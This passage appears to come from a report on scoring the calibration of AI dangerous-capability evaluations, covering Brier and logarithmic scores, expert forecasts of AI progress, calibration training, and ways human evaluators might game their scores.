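Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does ten. An evaluator who believes the 5 per cent figure expects one miss if the developer clears all 20 models, or 10 units of harm. Treating them all as above the threshold would produce 19 false alarms, or 19 units, so clearing them looks better. If three models are actually above the threshold, clearing them all does 30 units of harm and treating them all as above it does 17. The error that made so little difference to the Brier score therefore reverses the decision.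 In general, if a miss is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should clear a model only when the chance that it is above the threshold is below 1/(1 + *R*), which is about 9 per cent when *R* is ten.

Nobody knows *R* very precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives one relevant estimate, from a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Taken literally, that increase means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. But in a similar scenario, with a risk of 1.25 per cent, the experts thought that protection against jailbreaks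 and compulsory screening of DNA orders would lower the risk to 0.4 per cent. A miss therefore does much less expected harm if the developer keeps its safeguards on anyway, as Anthropic now plans to do for known weapons.

Multiplying the penalty for a miss by ten in the score itself would encourage evaluators to exaggerate the chance of a miss. An evaluator who believed this chance was 5 per cent would get the best expected score by reporting 34 per cent. It is better to score the probabilities in the ordinary way and consider the consequences of errors when deciding what to do.

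A record also has to include precautionary determinations, or an evaluator could avoid every miss by never clearing a model. Evaluators can attach a probability to these too. If a developer gives each of ten models a 30 per cent chance of having the capability, about three should turn out to have it. Caution about the other seven would prove unnecessary, but that is expected at 30 per cent and would not suggest that the developer had misjudged them.

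### How well experts judge AI capabilities

In the same 2025 study, the institute asked participants when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most thought it would be after 2030, more than five years away. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 could match a top team in April 2025. o3 reached that level in the months after the survey and before the study came out, so participants had not simply overlooked an existing result.

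Other forecasts of test scores have been too low as well. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress AI later made on four mathematics and language benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on a monthly survey the institute now also runs, reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Even if the result holds, 60 per cent was not necessarily a bad forecast. But Todd also mentions an earlier survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median date for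 a result of this kind was about 2054.

| Forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats the best virologist team on the Virology Capabilities Test | After 2030 | o3 matched a top team by April 2025 |
| Best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
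| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial | 27% | 5.2% |

Some of these results are less clear than they look. The programming forecast comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, where a reader's comment notes that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 per cent meant solving five. Todd, who is on the panel, puts the end-of-2025 score at 53 per cent. The task-length forecast, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was probably too low, but this is not yet certain because the May result was just short of it with seven months to go.

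The last row of the table shows an error in the opposite direction. Before the laboratory trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median virologist expected 30 per cent of novices to finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 40 per cent with AI. Superforecasters expected 8 and 16 per cent, much closer to the actual 6.6 and 5.2. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but the survey provides no evidence that knowing virology improved the forecasts. Virologists may have overestimated novices because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

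Experts have tended to underestimate how well models do on tests. In the one large trial available, they tended to overestimate how well novices do in a laboratory, with or without a model's help. Judging uplift requires estimating both. An evaluator who learned only from benchmark forecasts might trust every below-threshold finding less, and then raise false alarms about models that help people less than their scores suggest.

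The closest evidence on thresholds themselves comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI work, estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median estimate was 60 per cent for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30 per cent for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. The medians have a Brier score of about 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent to every question, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework.

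Epoch AI thinks the biological forecast was low mainly because people underestimated how much models could help non-experts. That may be true of the later models, but the questions were about OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology as a precaution, so a forecaster could have been right about the model and still been marked wrong. Some participants had also expected companies to avoid reporting alarming results. Evaluators should be scored only on their judgments of what a model can do, not on predicting what its developer will announce.

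In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Several evaluators could therefore each write down a probability before discussing a model, and the developer could publish the median and the spread. Combining their forecasts helps less if they all rely on the same flawed test.

### What feedback and training could improve

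People can learn to state better probabilities. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had volunteers make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after every session. Calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

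Short courses help too. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, studied a training module of less than an hour in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained ones. The same improvement would lower the invented evaluator's Brier score from 0.1375 to between 0.122 and 0.129, about as much as correcting the stated 5 per cent to 15.

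The training is cheap enough to be worth giving to evaluators anyway. Feedback is harder to provide, because at four judgments a year it would take 50 years to reach the 200 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers made in one session. By the time an outcome is known, the staff who made the judgment may have left, and their methods may be obsolete.

There is a little evidence about how feedback affects forecasters in this field. Three months after its first survey on the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute told 65 of the forecasters the results and surveyed them again. They now expected only 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts, which could explain the closer agreement, and nobody yet knows whether the new forecasts are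 better. Todd reports that by the end of 2025 he had corrected two mistakes. He had expected progress to slow back to its earlier trend, and he had treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark as trivial when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. He found that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is one person's assessment of his own record, but it suggests that explaining an error can be useful even when there are too few outcomes for a reliable score.

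Evaluators could get faster feedback by predicting the answers to smaller questions. For each model, they might predict its score with ten times the token budget, whether an outside group will beat the published result within three months, and how many steps of a laboratory task novices will complete. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) uses only questions about events that have not happened yet, so no one can have seen the answers. Practice questions for evaluators should follow the same rule.

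Ten such questions per model would give an evaluator 40 outcomes a year. Practice on these questions would probably improve judgments about elicitation, because it is so similar to the real task. It is much less certain that it would help someone judge whether a high score means real danger. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about long-run risks, so it could not be used to decide whose beliefs deserved more trust. Alexander (2026) raises a similar problem about AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They now match the best people on ordinary questions, but it is still unclear how far their success extends to unusual ones.

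### How evaluators might game a score

The Brier score discourages dishonesty because evaluators can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If an evaluator believes that the chance of a mistake is *p* but reports *f*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*.

The Brier penalty for understating a risk is tiny, though. An evaluator who believes 5 per cent and says 1 per cent worsens their expected score by only 0.0016, which hardly matters if the lower number helps a client release its most important product. A logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalises understating small probabilities more heavily. If the event happens, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 after a forecast of 1 per cent and 3.0 after one of 5 per cent, while the Brier penalties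 are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.90.

Competition can reward exaggeration. Suppose that ten evaluators judge the same 20 models, and all believe that each finding of no dangerous capability has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The evaluator with the best Brier score wins a contract. Nine report 5 per cent and the tenth reports zero. If no finding turns out to be wrong, which happens about 36 per cent of the time, the tenth evaluator wins. If it had also reported 5 per cent, all ten would have tied and it would have had only a one in ten chance of winning the contract. Funders should therefore avoid giving all the work to the top scorer.

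Evaluators can also pad the record with easy calls. If the evaluator in the example adds 80 weak models and gives each a 0.1 per cent chance of being above the threshold, and all 80 are below it, their score falls from 0.1375 to 0.0275 without any improvement in judgment. Comparing them with someone who forecast the same calls exposes this. A skill score does so with

1 − (evaluator's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score).

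If a reference panel had said 15 per cent for the original 20 models and 0.1 per cent for the easy ones, the evaluator's skill score would be about −0.08 both before and after the padding. Beating a reference forecast is hard. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicted "below the threshold" would have looked very good for most of the history of these assessments, until the assessments reached the models for which the answer mattered.

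Some tactics don't involve the probabilities. An evaluator can choose a threshold so vague that nobody can prove a mistake, decline to make calls on borderline models, or accept a resolution rule that requires an unrealistically strong re-test. A developer that judges its own models can refuse access to outsiders or retire a model before they test it. The random draw is a partial remedy. If it selects a call and the developer blocks the re-test without a good reason, whoever keeps the record can score that call as wrong. A call with a stated 5 per cent chance of error would then add 0.9025 to the total, as much as a proven mistake.
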